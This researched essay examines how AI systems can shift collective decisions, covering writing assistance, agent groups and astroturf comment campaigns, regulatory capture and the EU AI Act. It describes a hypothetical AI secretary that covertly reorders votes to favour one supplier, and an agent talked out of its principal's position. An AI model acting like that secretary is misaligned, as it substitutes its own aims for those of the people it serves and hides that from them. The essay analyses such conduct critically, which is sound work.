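In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about political proposals, and an AI model produced its own versions, which the writers could edit. Writers changed only 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know which was which thought the AI versions came from people who were more extreme (by 4.5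 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8 points). In a follow-up, AI text was more persuasive when it distorted readers' impressions of the writer more.

People's views can seem more extreme without the average shifting in either direction. If two neighbours' views are at 30 and 70 on a scale and readers place them at 25 and 75, the average is still 50. But the gap readers see is 50 points instead of 40, which could make a compromise look harder than it is.

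It is unclear how easily developers could fix these problems. The abstract of a shorter version of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, written for the machine learning conference ICML, describes the biases as "easily controllable" through simple changes to a model's instructions. But when Röttger and colleagues told models to preserve the writer's position, the writers still seemed about as extreme as without that instruction. Both findings could be right, because a platform may find it easier to push a model's bias towards a side it chooses than to remove the bias.

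Editing could also change a decision without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a council reconsiders a plan only if it receives at least 50 strong objections. Residents send in 45 strong objections and 20 mild ones, and an AI writing tool makes ten of the mild ones sound strong. The council now counts 55 and reconsiders, although no resident feels more strongly than before. Neither study tested a case like this.

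### Groups of AI agents

Researchers can run far more discussions if all the participants are AI agents. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent answer questions after reading the opinions of five others. The questions had correct answers, and the researchers secretly told some of the five to argue for a wrong one. Most models' accuracy held up with one or two misleading peers but collapsed with three. Longer arguments from a single misleading peer also did more damage. On some questions, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs.

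Following the majority can be reasonable, because agreement among three of five advisers is good evidence if the advisers are usually right and reach their views independently. The agent couldn't know that these peers had instructions to mislead it. Being swayed more by longer arguments is harder to defend, because a longer argument for the same wrong answer needn't contain better evidence.

Length may also matter in human groups. In the charity experiment, the summarising facilitator wrote 186 words per discussion, more than the three members combined (128). That could have given it extra influence, but Parisi and colleagues didn't vary message length separately from content.

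In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different facts about moral dilemmas and news stories, then had them discuss each case for three rounds. The agents' positions converged, but 22% to 72% of the important facts disappeared from the group's answers. Discussion seems to cause much of the loss. On news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the important facts when they all talked to each other, but 19% when they went through three rounds without interacting.

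"Lost" here means that no agent mentioned the fact in its last response. A person can leave a fact out of a closing statement and still take it into account, but the loss does seem to affect judgement. On moral questions that a single model had answered correctly with all the facts, the groups got about one in five wrong.

These studies can't settle what happens in human groups. Neither included people, and Ko and colleagues mostly used older, smaller models. In Wan and colleagues' groups, the agents' majority position also matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and how the agents communicated. Members of a human committee don't share training data, and they have memories, interests and relationships that the agents lack. The studies are more useful for suggesting what to test, such as whether people give more weight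 to a moderator's longer summaries, and which facts are still part of the discussion when the group votes.

The findings apply more directly when people send AI agents to decide for them. Suppose the charity's treasurer, who favours selling the building, sends an agent to vote at the meeting. The other trustees' agents persuade it that the sale is a bad idea, and the sale fails by 3 votes to 2. The treasurer still wants to sell, and a survey of the five trustees would show no change of opinion. An evaluator would have to compare the agent's vote with the treasurer's own view to find out what happened.

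## What do cases of institutional capture show?

*Institutional capture* is steady influence by a special interest over a body meant to serve the public. Researchers can't easily reproduce it in a laboratory because it involves real officials and can take years, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. In one recent case, Southern California's air quality regulator rejected a clean heating plan after receiving more than 20,000 emails against it. Public records confirm the emails and the vote. Some news reports presented this as AI swaying a public decision, but the evidence that the emails were fake, or that they changed the result, is much weaker.

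### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules, for furnaces and water heaters, to reduce the nitrogen oxides that form smog. The rules set targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30% of heater sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and would have charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas heater sold. People could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

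Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, campaigned against the rules and hired CiviClick, a Washington company that advertised itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Klink is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), which opposed the rules. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says in a sponsored Campaigns & Elections interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, that the company contacted more than half a million people and generated over 20,000 messages. The district amended the rules halfway through, so the campaign ran a second round, which Klink says produced three times as many emails as the first.

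The district's board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 on 6 June 2025 and sent them back to a committee. About 250 people joined the meeting.

The emails became a public controversy in February 2026, when the Los Angeles Times published an investigation based on public records, reprinted as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The district's cybersecurity team had contacted some of the listed senders to check that the emails were theirs. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent an email and three said they knew nothing about it. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff had contacted 172 people and had also noticed some strange messages, including one that thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule the district had written. Several emails under different names came from a single CiviClick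 address.

Clevinger denies that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, though the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. CiviClick also denies sending any email without consent. Klink told the Los Angeles Times that CiviClick had educated residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board, but did not say who had paid for the campaign.

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the suspected astroturf campaign, meaning one disguised as a grassroots movement (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case that month, and no prosecutor appears to have published a finding since. The district later said that its review of the emails' language and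 metadata had made it suspicious, but it did not conclude that AI had written them (Planning Magazine, *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*).

### What is established and what is inferred

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20,000 opposing emails came through CiviClick | Public records, district staff and the company's own account | Established |
| The board rejected the rules by 7 to 5 | The recorded vote | Established |
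| Three people said they knew nothing of emails in their names | Replies to the district | Established |
| CiviClick sent many emails without consent | Three of five replies, and some strange messages | Inferred; the company denies it |
| AI wrote the emails | The company's advertising | Inferred; the company denies it |
| The emails decided the vote | Their unusual number, insiders' opinions and the campaign's own boasts | Inferred |

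Five replies are weak evidence about 20,000 emails. If the five were a random sample of the senders, the share who knew nothing about their email could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They probably weren't a random sample, because 167 of the 172 people didn't answer. The share of the 172 who hadn't sent their emails could be anywhere from under 2%, if all 167 had sent theirs, to about 99%, if none had. People who discover an email they never sent have a good reason to reply, which would make the problem look worse than it is. Somebody who clicked a button in a campaign message may also have forgotten doing so.

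Whether AI wrote the emails is a separate question from whether the senders agreed to them, since people can approve letters drafted by AI and letters can be forged without it. California has since passed SB 1159, which was added to the state's statutes on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The bill provides that AI systems aren't "members of the public" under the state's open meeting and public records laws (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)*, 2026). The law wouldn't have resolved the South Coast case, because the emails carried people's names. The district would still have had to find out whether those people had agreed to send them.

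CiviClick may not have been the only organised source of comments. *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, a searchable database built by a coalition that supported the rules, also lists Swing Strategies, a Sacramento firm, as a major bulk submitter. The coalition leaves open whether the residents consented.

### Whose mind changed?

The campaign didn't change the board's decision procedure. The same members decided on the same rules by majority vote. The emails had no formal weight in that vote, so they could affect the result only through the members who read or heard about them.

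Suppose a board member likes the rules but tries to vote as constituents would want. The member thinks 60% of constituents support the rules, then sees thousands of opposing emails, lowers that estimate to 35% and votes no. If the emails were fake, they changed the member's belief about what constituents think, but not constituents' views or the member's own opinion of the rules. A survey asking constituents and board members whether they liked the rules would miss this change, but asking members what their constituents thought would reveal it.

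In that scenario, the campaign distorts an input to the decision and changes the beliefs of the few people who make it. It resembles adding fake respondents to a poll, except that officials expect a pollster to have tried to find a representative sample. Even if every email was genuine, 20,000 people would be only about 0.1% of the district's residents, and CiviClick chose whom to contact.

The campaign may also have changed residents' minds. Klink called it education, and some people who heard about the cost may have turned against the rules, while others may have misunderstood them. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) notes that opponents including SoCalGas wrongly described the rules as a "ban" on gas appliances. A resident who believed this could have sent an email that the district's check on senders would have counted as genuine, even though it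 was based on a false belief.

### Did the emails decide the vote?

Clevinger says the campaign won by one vote. With a result of 7 to 5, one member changing sides would have produced a tie, and two would have reversed it. So the emails needed to influence only one or two members to change the result.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, since most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. Their opinion is informed, but the district's spokeswoman couldn't say whether the campaign had influenced the members. In a sponsored article, Klink said that CiviClick's work made the ultimate difference, but a consultant and a software company have obvious reasons to take credit for a victory.

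The board was under other pressure. In the weeks before the vote, US Attorney Bill Essayli warned that the federal government would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's gas ban in 2023. Klink's statement mentions opposition from almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups.

V. Manuel Perez, one of the members who voted no, gave reasons that don't depend on the emails. Riverside County's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025) lists his reasons as the cost to homeowners and small businesses, concerns about the electrical grid and a lack of support from city councils in the Coachella Valley. Politicians' public explanations can leave out what influenced them, so the emails could still have affected his vote. Lobbying may also have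 influenced the councils' opposition, because Takemura reports that SoCalGas and allied groups encouraged local officials to write letters, testify and pass resolutions against the rules.

A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area was much smaller. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company working for the Bay Area Council, a business group, sent regulators at least 85 emails about a rule to phase out gas water heaters. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the emails in their names. The regulator's staff then recommended delaying the rule by a year. Eighty-five emails may be enough to influence an agency that normally hears from few people, but the staff may have had other reasons for recommending the delay.

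Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter as the campaign. The council didn't answer questions about how it used the money, so it's unclear whether Chevron paid for the emails.

### The net neutrality comments

Flooding a regulator with comments doesn't require generative AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018) describes bots that used the identities of dead people, and comments under the names of living people who hadn't written them.

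In May 2021, the New York Attorney General's office reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. They came from both sides.

| Source | Position | Fake comments |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by broadband companies | For repeal | 8.5 million |
| One 19-year-old college student | Against repeal | 7.7 million |
| Other sources | Against repeal | 1.6 million |

The student used software that invented names and addresses. The broadband campaign paid marketing firms to find real people who would agree to send comments, but the firms fabricated nearly all the agreements. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew. A contractor paid for a guaranteed number of letters may therefore deceive its client as well as the agency, which is one reason an investigator would need the contractor's records and not just the client's word.

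The fake comments probably didn't change the FCC's decision by misleading it about public opinion. Fake comments against repeal outnumbered those in favour by about 800,000, yet the commissioners voted 3 to 2 for repeal, along party lines. The chair, Ajit Pai, had proposed repeal before the comment period opened. Federal agencies are also supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than count the comments as votes. An effect is more plausible at South Coast, where large numbers of comments were rare and many members held local elected office, but those differences don't prove there was one.

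Comments can also help officials who have already made up their minds. The New York investigation found that the broadband campaign's organisers wanted to give Pai cover for the repeal. An official can point to millions of supportive comments to make an unpopular decision look more acceptable, even if the comments changed nobody's opinion of the policy.

Fake comments can also hide useful information. Balla (2024), in *Technology and Public Commenting*, warns that mass campaigns and computer-generated comments make it harder for agencies to find new information from people a rule would affect. At the FCC, any such information was among 22 million submissions. An agency that ignores comment totals can still make a worse decision if it misses an important argument.

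Generative AI could make such campaigns harder to detect by easily varying the letters, as AI swarms can vary their posts. Clevinger says CiviClick sent personalised messages instead of standard form letters, though the company says it didn't use AI to do so.

### Slower forms of influence

Companies can influence a regulator for years, while an email campaign may last a few months. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about whether and how AI companies try to capture policy in the United States. They use "regulatory capture" to mean that an industry gets regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. The experts worried most about AI companies securing no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasises some goals at the expense of others.

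The table shows the channels of influence that the experts mentioned most often.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers) | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Several forms of institutional capture work mainly by changing beliefs. A company that knows more about its products than the regulator does can mislead the regulator by choosing which tests to run, even if every result it provides is accurate. In cultural capture through status, officials may give extra weight to advice from people whose success they admire. Agenda-setting, like the nondecision-making that Bachrach and Baratz described, can work with or without changing beliefs.

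Staffing isn't among the six most common answers, but it can change a decision without persuading anyone, just as appointing two new trustees would reverse the charity's vote. A government could change the decision of a closely divided safety panel by replacing a member who wants strict tests with someone from industry who has always preferred lighter ones. Panel members who hope for jobs in the industry may also become more lenient, whether or not their beliefs change.

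The Bay Area dispute includes a possible example of slower influence through procedure. Besides opposing the water heater rule, the Bay Area Council wanted the regulator to include more economic studies in its reports on all future rules. Environmental advocates told Green that this could benefit refineries such as Chevron's. More studies might improve decisions by revealing real costs, but they might also delay every new rule and direct officials' attention to costs more than health benefits, even if nobody sent another email.

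Wei and colleagues' evidence is the judgement of 17 experts they interviewed. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, but that doesn't show that it is the most powerful channel or that it changed any particular policy. Experts who follow the same debates may have picked up the same explanations, and people worried about capture may be quicker to notice it. Regulators also need companies' technical knowledge, so evidence that companies influenced them doesn't alone show that private interests won at the public's expense. The interviews are most useful as a list of things to look for in records of meetings, appointments and draft laws.

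### Why immunity to agenda control doesn't prevent capture

If companies can gain influence through the agenda, one response is to find conditions under which changing the agenda can never alter a committee's choices. Anesi and Yu prove that under these conditions, another form of manipulation reliably benefits the manipulator. A special interest that forces its favourite policy through even once will not get less of that policy in the long run.

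In the model, a committee repeatedly chooses a policy, sees how it works and updates its opinion of that policy. Forcing a policy through now is therefore risky for lobbyists, because it changes what the committee learns and could lead it to reject the policy later.

Suppose a committee chooses one of three pilot schemes each year, and a lobby wants scheme A. Without interference, the committee would choose B in the first year and A in the next two. The lobby forces it to choose A in the first year instead.

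If the committee is immune to agenda control, it has a Condorcet winner every year. At the start, B was the winner, beating both A and C. Members learned only about A in the first year, so B still beats C, and the committee must choose A or B in the second year. If it chooses B, it has tried A and B once each, as it would have without the lobby, so it chooses A in the third year. If it chooses A in the second year, the lobby already has its two years of A. Either way, A runs for at least as long as it would have without interference.

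Forcing a policy through can backfire when the agenda does matter. In Anesi and Yu's example, three members choose between a safe policy and two experimental ones. Left alone, they try the first experiment, which turns out badly, and then choose the second in every later period. If a lobby forces the second experiment through at the start, its results lead one member to prefer the safe policy, which then beats both experiments. Because everyone already knows what the safe policy does, the committee learns nothing from using it and never changes course. Over ten periods, the lobby gets its policy once, when it would have got it nine times by doing nothing.

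The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The committee chooses through a series of votes between two alternatives, and members look ahead to later votes.
- Members are never indifferent between two policies.
- Trying a policy teaches members only about that policy.
- A member's preference between two policies depends only on what members have learned about those two.

The main version uses majority voting with an odd number of members, but Anesi and Yu extend it to some other voting rules. They place very few limits on how members learn, so members may be careful statisticians or very naive.

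The third assumption leaves out some common situations. If a trial of electric water heaters also teaches a board about electric furnaces, the argument in the pilot scheme example fails. The model also omits backlash. At South Coast, reports about the emails led officials to demand an investigation and the district to consider checking that a human had sent each comment. A lobby that expects to be found out might do better to stay away, whatever the committee's agenda.

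The theorem doesn't imply that committees immune to agenda control are easier to capture, that special interests capture them more often, or that other committees are safe. It assumes the lobby can force its policy through, and it ignores the cost of doing so. When a committee decides only once and nobody learns from the result, a lobby that can make its policy more likely has no reason not to do so, so the theorem adds little to the explanation of a single vote like South Coast's. The theorem also isn't about AI. An AI system might make influence cheaper, but the model doesn't include that cost.

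### From mechanism to cause

Good records can show how comments reached an agency. The clearest example comes from New Mexico, where residents complained that their names had appeared without permission on comments supporting Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, examined all 17,419 comments on the project's air quality permit. Bowling (2026) reports the October findings in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*.

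Between 10,000 and 10,600 comments used the same letter supporting the project and came from about 9,000 internet addresses. Another 4,700, most of them against the permit, came from 17 addresses. One computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations, and several of the officials said they hadn't authorised the comments sent in their names.

These numbers leave the balance of opinion very uncertain. If the agency threw out only the form letters, opponents would probably be in the majority. If it threw out only the comments from the 17 addresses, supporters would have a larger lead. Throwing out both would leave roughly 2,100 to 2,700 comments, about an eighth of the total. It might also exclude the views of real people, since many residents can willingly sign the same letter, and a campaign group can collect individual comments and send them from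 one computer. Torrez wrote that the findings did not establish who was responsible for any comment or what they intended.

An investigator with more records could settle some of this by contacting a random sample of the people named and following up with those who didn't answer. But even a complete list of fake comments wouldn't show what the officials would have decided without them. That would require evidence of what the officials thought beforehand, such as earlier drafts, private messages or meeting notes. If a South Coast board member had planned to support the rules, cited the emails when changing sides and heard no other new argument, that would be good evidence that the emails changed that vote. No published account appears to contain evidence like this.

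Reported cases also can't show how often such campaigns succeed. Journalists are more likely to investigate a flood of comments when the side it supports wins, and some campaigns are discovered only by luck. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails that CiviClick had helped produce in support of a gas pipeline, and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the emails. If the commissioners hadn't replied, they might have kept believing that these constituents wanted the pipeline.

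## When is a change to a decision procedure a harm?

Every vote needs a list of options, a set of voters and a counting rule, and somebody has to choose them. Anyone who claims that an AI system distorted a result by changing one of these therefore has to say what the undistorted result would have been, and often there is no good answer.

The committee choosing between suppliers A, B and C shows why. Its members' preferences form a cycle, so if they don't look ahead, the supplier held back for the final vote wins. Alphabetical order favours C, and reverse alphabetical order favours A. Keeping last year's order preserves any advantage that somebody built into it. Drawing lots treats the suppliers equally, but chance then decides which one wins.

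Riker thought that no voting method avoids this problem. In a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Voting Theory and Fair Division*, he wrote that "those in control of procedures can manipulate the agenda" and that everyone else can still misreport what they want.

Persuasion has a similar problem, because good arguments also change minds. If someone's support for a policy rises by ten points after a conversation with a chatbot, we can't tell from the rating whether the chatbot informed or misled them.

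### A standard for changes of mind

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares a model's influence with the effect of deliberation among citizens. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. The organisers then survey the participants again. People who disagree about which way opinion should move may still agree that this is a fair way to move it.

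The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbot behaviour. They recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six AI models and rated the proposals again. About three-quarters discussed that topic with the model, and the rest talked about travel.

After people discussed the topic, their ratings differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on political questions and 1.30 on questions about chatbots. Some of this is noise, since people seldom give the same rating twice. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chats (p = 0.02 for the political questions and 0.01 for the chatbot questions). People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern.

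But the chats didn't bring people closer together the way deliberation had. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls and didn't detectably change after the chats. The overall spread of opinion shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the chats, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear.

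The result is fairly reassuring about how these models influence people when nobody tells them to persuade. It doesn't show that any particular conversation was free of manipulation, because a model could lie to someone and still move them in the direction that deliberation would have. A model could also fail the comparison for a good reason, such as giving people accurate information that the experts had left out of the briefing. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge these limits and advise against training models to match the benchmark. They also left out immigration because deliberative polls go out of date.

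A similar standard for procedures might start with what members would agree to before knowing whom each procedure favoured. Suppose they agree to draw lots for the order of votes. An evaluator could then give an AI system ten committees with the same cycle of preferences and let it set the agendas. If supplier A won in nine of them, that would be suspicious, because drawing lots would give A nine or more wins in only about one of every 2,800 sets of ten committees. Researchers use the same reasoning when they compare a district map with thousands of alternatives.

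No published benchmark appears to do this for agendas. If one did, the members would need a procedure for agreeing to draw lots, and those who could guess which method favoured them would have a reason to argue for that method. DeliberationBench mostly avoids this weakness.

### Testing a reordered agenda

Without an agreed baseline, people judge changes to a procedure in other ways. Suppose the supplier committee has an AI secretary. The usual agenda puts A against B first, and C would win. The secretary instead puts B against C first and leaves A for the second vote, so A wins. The secretary says nothing false, and no member's ranking of the suppliers changes.

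If the committee's rules leave the order to the chair, the secretary had no authority to change it, even if the change made no difference. The case is harder if the members told the secretary to "arrange the agenda". They presumably wanted a well-run meeting and weren't asking the secretary to choose the supplier.

Company law recognises this difference. In *Howard Smith v Ampol Petroleum* (1974), the directors of an Australian company had the power to issue new shares. They used it to turn two shareholders' majority into a minority, so that another company's takeover bid could succeed. The Privy Council set the share issue aside because the directors had used their power for an improper purpose, even though they weren't seeking personal gain.

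The secretary's role matters too. Everyone expects committee members to take sides, so they can argue for whichever order suits them, but a secretary is supposed to work for all of them. The same change could be ordinary politics if a member proposed it and the others agreed, and an abuse if the secretary made it to help A. But authority can't be the only test, since the North Carolina legislators who drew a map to elect ten Republicans had the legal power to draw it.

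**Openness.** The secretary hasn't hidden the change, since the members can read the new order on the agenda, but they may not realise what it does. An open secretary would tell them that whichever supplier is held back usually wins, and that the secretary held back A for that reason.

In this case, telling them before the vote could change the result. Members 2 and 3 both prefer C to A, so once they look ahead to the final round, they vote for C in the first round, and C wins.

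Openness helps less when people can't respond. Voters may know exactly how a legislature redrew their district and still be unable to undo it. An AI secretary's stated reason may also not be its real one. The members can more easily check its account of the effects, by asking which supplier would win under each order.

The reordered agenda passes the equal-weight test, because each member has one vote in each round and all the votes count equally. The test is good for detecting vote dilution, such as scheduling a meeting for when the charity's treasurer is away, but it doesn't detect agenda control. It also needs its own baseline, as the disputes over American district maps show.

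The members' own preferences don't settle whether the change was a harm. Two of the three members prefer C, the supplier they would have had, to A, the supplier they got, which makes the change look harmful. But the preferences form a cycle, because a majority also prefers B to C and a majority prefers A to B. The usual agenda, which leads to C, would therefore also look harmful if it were compared with one that led to B.

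The test works better when the procedure kept a Condorcet winner from being chosen, as when someone added a second economist to a shortlist. It is clearest when everyone is worse off, as in the example from Ali and colleagues in which all three voters preferred the starting point to the final policy. Even then, the test depends only on the result, so a secretary that secretly broke the rules and happened to improve the outcome would pass. Google DeepMind's idea of process harm is useful here because it doesn't depend on whether the attempt succeeds.

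Another test is whether people would accept the change once they knew about it. Members 2 and 3 would probably object if they learned what the secretary had done, since both preferred C to A. But members 1 and 2 could have complained about the usual agenda, because they prefer B to C. Asking members whether they like the result therefore repeats the previous test. A more useful question is whether they would let the secretary set the order in the same way next time if they didn't know which supplier it would favour.

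Authority and openness are the best places to start, because an investigator can check them from rules and records without knowing how anyone ranked the suppliers. A secretary wrongs the members by exceeding its authority or concealing what it is doing, even if the result stays the same, though how much damage it does depends on the result. A change is usually ordinary politics if everyone can see it, understand its effect and respond with a proposal of their own.

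### Why people accept decisions they lose

Political scientists use the term *losers' consent* for the willingness of people who didn't get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that this willingness depends less on the outcome alone than on whether the process seemed fair.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI could make people more willing to accept decisions they disagreed with. They recruited 181 people online and used proposals about the minimum wage, race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should favour domestic workers. Some participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. Separately, some explored a chart of people who had taken part in interviews, arranged by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support each proposal.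 They read about the experiences of three people with different views and could listen to recordings of them. All participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences.

People who used the chart rated the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views. The chart didn't consistently make them more curious about others or more willing to talk to them, and it sometimes drew attention to how divided people were.

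The experiment suggests that an AI system can make losing easier to accept without giving anyone the result they wanted. This is useful if the process was fair. But the supplier committee's secretary could offer the same kind of chart after reordering the agenda, and members 2 and 3 might then feel better about a result the secretary had arranged. Their acceptance would be good evidence of fairness only if they knew how the secretary had set the order. The chart could also mislead them if the model predicted people's views poorly, although participants could dispute their placement on it.

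The participants were judging decisions that would not affect their wages or jobs, so people with more at stake may be harder to satisfy. They may also care about outcomes over many decisions. Someone who loses today under a fair procedure can hope to win another time, but loses that hope if the secretary's agendas always favour the same member.

### A defence of manipulation

In voting theory, manipulation means strategic voting, in which people vote for something other than their favourite to get a better result. Most voting theorists treat it as a flaw to minimise, but *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) argues that democrats shouldn't worry about the possibility of it.

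One objection to strategic voting is that it is dishonest. Dowding and van Hees reply with the 2000 US presidential election, when some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore to keep George W. Bush out. Given that Nader couldn't win, these voters wanted Gore to. They were no more dishonest than someone who buys beer because they can't afford champagne. Dowding and van Hees call this *sincere manipulation*, because people vote for the result they are trying to bring about.

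They contrast it with a case in which four people choose between *x*, *y* and *z*. The status quo is *x*, which wins unless another option gets more first-place votes than every other option. One person puts *y* first, one puts *x* first and two put *z* first, so *z* wins. The person who wants *x* likes *z* least. If that person puts *y* first instead, *y* and *z* tie, and *x* wins by default. This is insincere because the person votes for *y* in order to get *x*.

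Dowding and van Hees prove that under some voting rules, a group that can gain from strategic voting can always do so sincerely. The only requirement is that the winning option still wins if some people move it to the top of their rankings and nobody else changes theirs. Plurality voting meets this requirement.

Another objection is that strategic voting makes decisions less transparent. It rewards people who understand the system, wastes effort, encourages voters to hide their preferences, and makes politicians' voting records harder to interpret and results harder to predict. Dowding and van Hees answer that most of these problems come from unequal information, not from strategic voting itself. They add that the chance to vote strategically gives people a reason to learn how the system works and what others want. They consider unpredictability the strongest objection and accept that manipulation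 can do serious damage in particular cases.

Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* describes several ways strategic voting can be harmful. A candidate whom most voters like can lose because each voter expects the others to vote for someone else. Afterwards, nobody knows how popular that candidate was, which makes it harder to find a better choice next time. Less informed voters cast less effective votes. Even if everyone is equally good at voting strategically, doing so takes effort they could have used for something else.

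Simulation studies reach conflicting results on whether strategic voting is harmful. Lehtinen (2015), in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory*, finds that it is typically beneficial because it lets people express how strongly they care. Broadly acceptable candidates pick up more strategic votes than candidates with passionate supporters and many opponents. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) finds that manipulation almost always leaves the group worse off. That study adds one manipulator to an otherwise sincere electorate, whereas Lehtinen's simulations let voters in general act strategically. Both findings could therefore be right, and strategic voting may do less harm when everyone can do it.

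That possibility counts against extending the defence to an AI secretary. Dowding and van Hees set agenda-setting aside, and their argument fits it badly because any voter can vote strategically, but only the secretary can change the agenda. The other members can learn how the agenda works, but that knowledge is of little use if they have no right to propose a different order. A secretary that reads everyone's messages may also know far more about the members' preferences than they know about each other's. If unequal information is the real problem, as Dowding and van Hees say, such a secretary is one of the worst cases.

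The defence is more convincing for politicians who control an agenda openly. Voters may elect a party partly so that its leaders will decide which bills come first, and they can vote it out if they dislike the results.

### What European Union law covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some forms of manipulation outright. Under Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, companies may not sell or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

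- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- It thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to somebody else.

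The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines confirm that a system must meet all the conditions to be banned under this provision.

The supplier committee's secretary probably falls outside the ban. The committee made a decision it wouldn't otherwise have made, which might meet one of the ban's conditions even though no member changed their mind, because Article 5 mentions groups. But the members knew the options and the order of the votes, so it is hard to say that the secretary impaired their ability to decide. A lawyer could argue that they also needed to know the effect of the order. Even if that argument succeeded, the ban requires significant harm, which choosing a different supplier would rarely cause.

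Vote dilution that deceives no one is even harder to fit into Article 5. If the charity's assistant openly books a meeting for a week when the treasurer is away, the other four trustees can make as informed a decision as before. Fake poll respondents fit better because they deceive people, but a regulator would still have to show that the deception changed a decision and was likely to cause significant harm.

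The Act comes closer to covering outcomes in its list of high-risk uses, which includes AI systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The list therefore treats the result and voters' behaviour as separate things that a system might influence. High-risk status brings duties such as risk management and human oversight rather than a ban. The category doesn't cover votes in committees or on company boards, and it excludes systems whose output people aren't directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign. That exclusion might also apply to software that draws electoral districts, because voters are affected by the map but don't use the software.

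The Act also places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide to meeting them, appeared in July 2025. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies only to the most advanced models. According to a statement collected in *AI Act Documents*, the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

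According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, those companies must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

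This definition is broader than Article 5 in one way, because a company has to consider, before anyone is harmed, what its model could enable. But it still describes influence on people, so a model that changed a parliament's decision by reordering its votes, without persuading, deceiving or targeting anyone, wouldn't clearly fall within it. The Code also expects companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and a serious threat to the right to vote could count as one.

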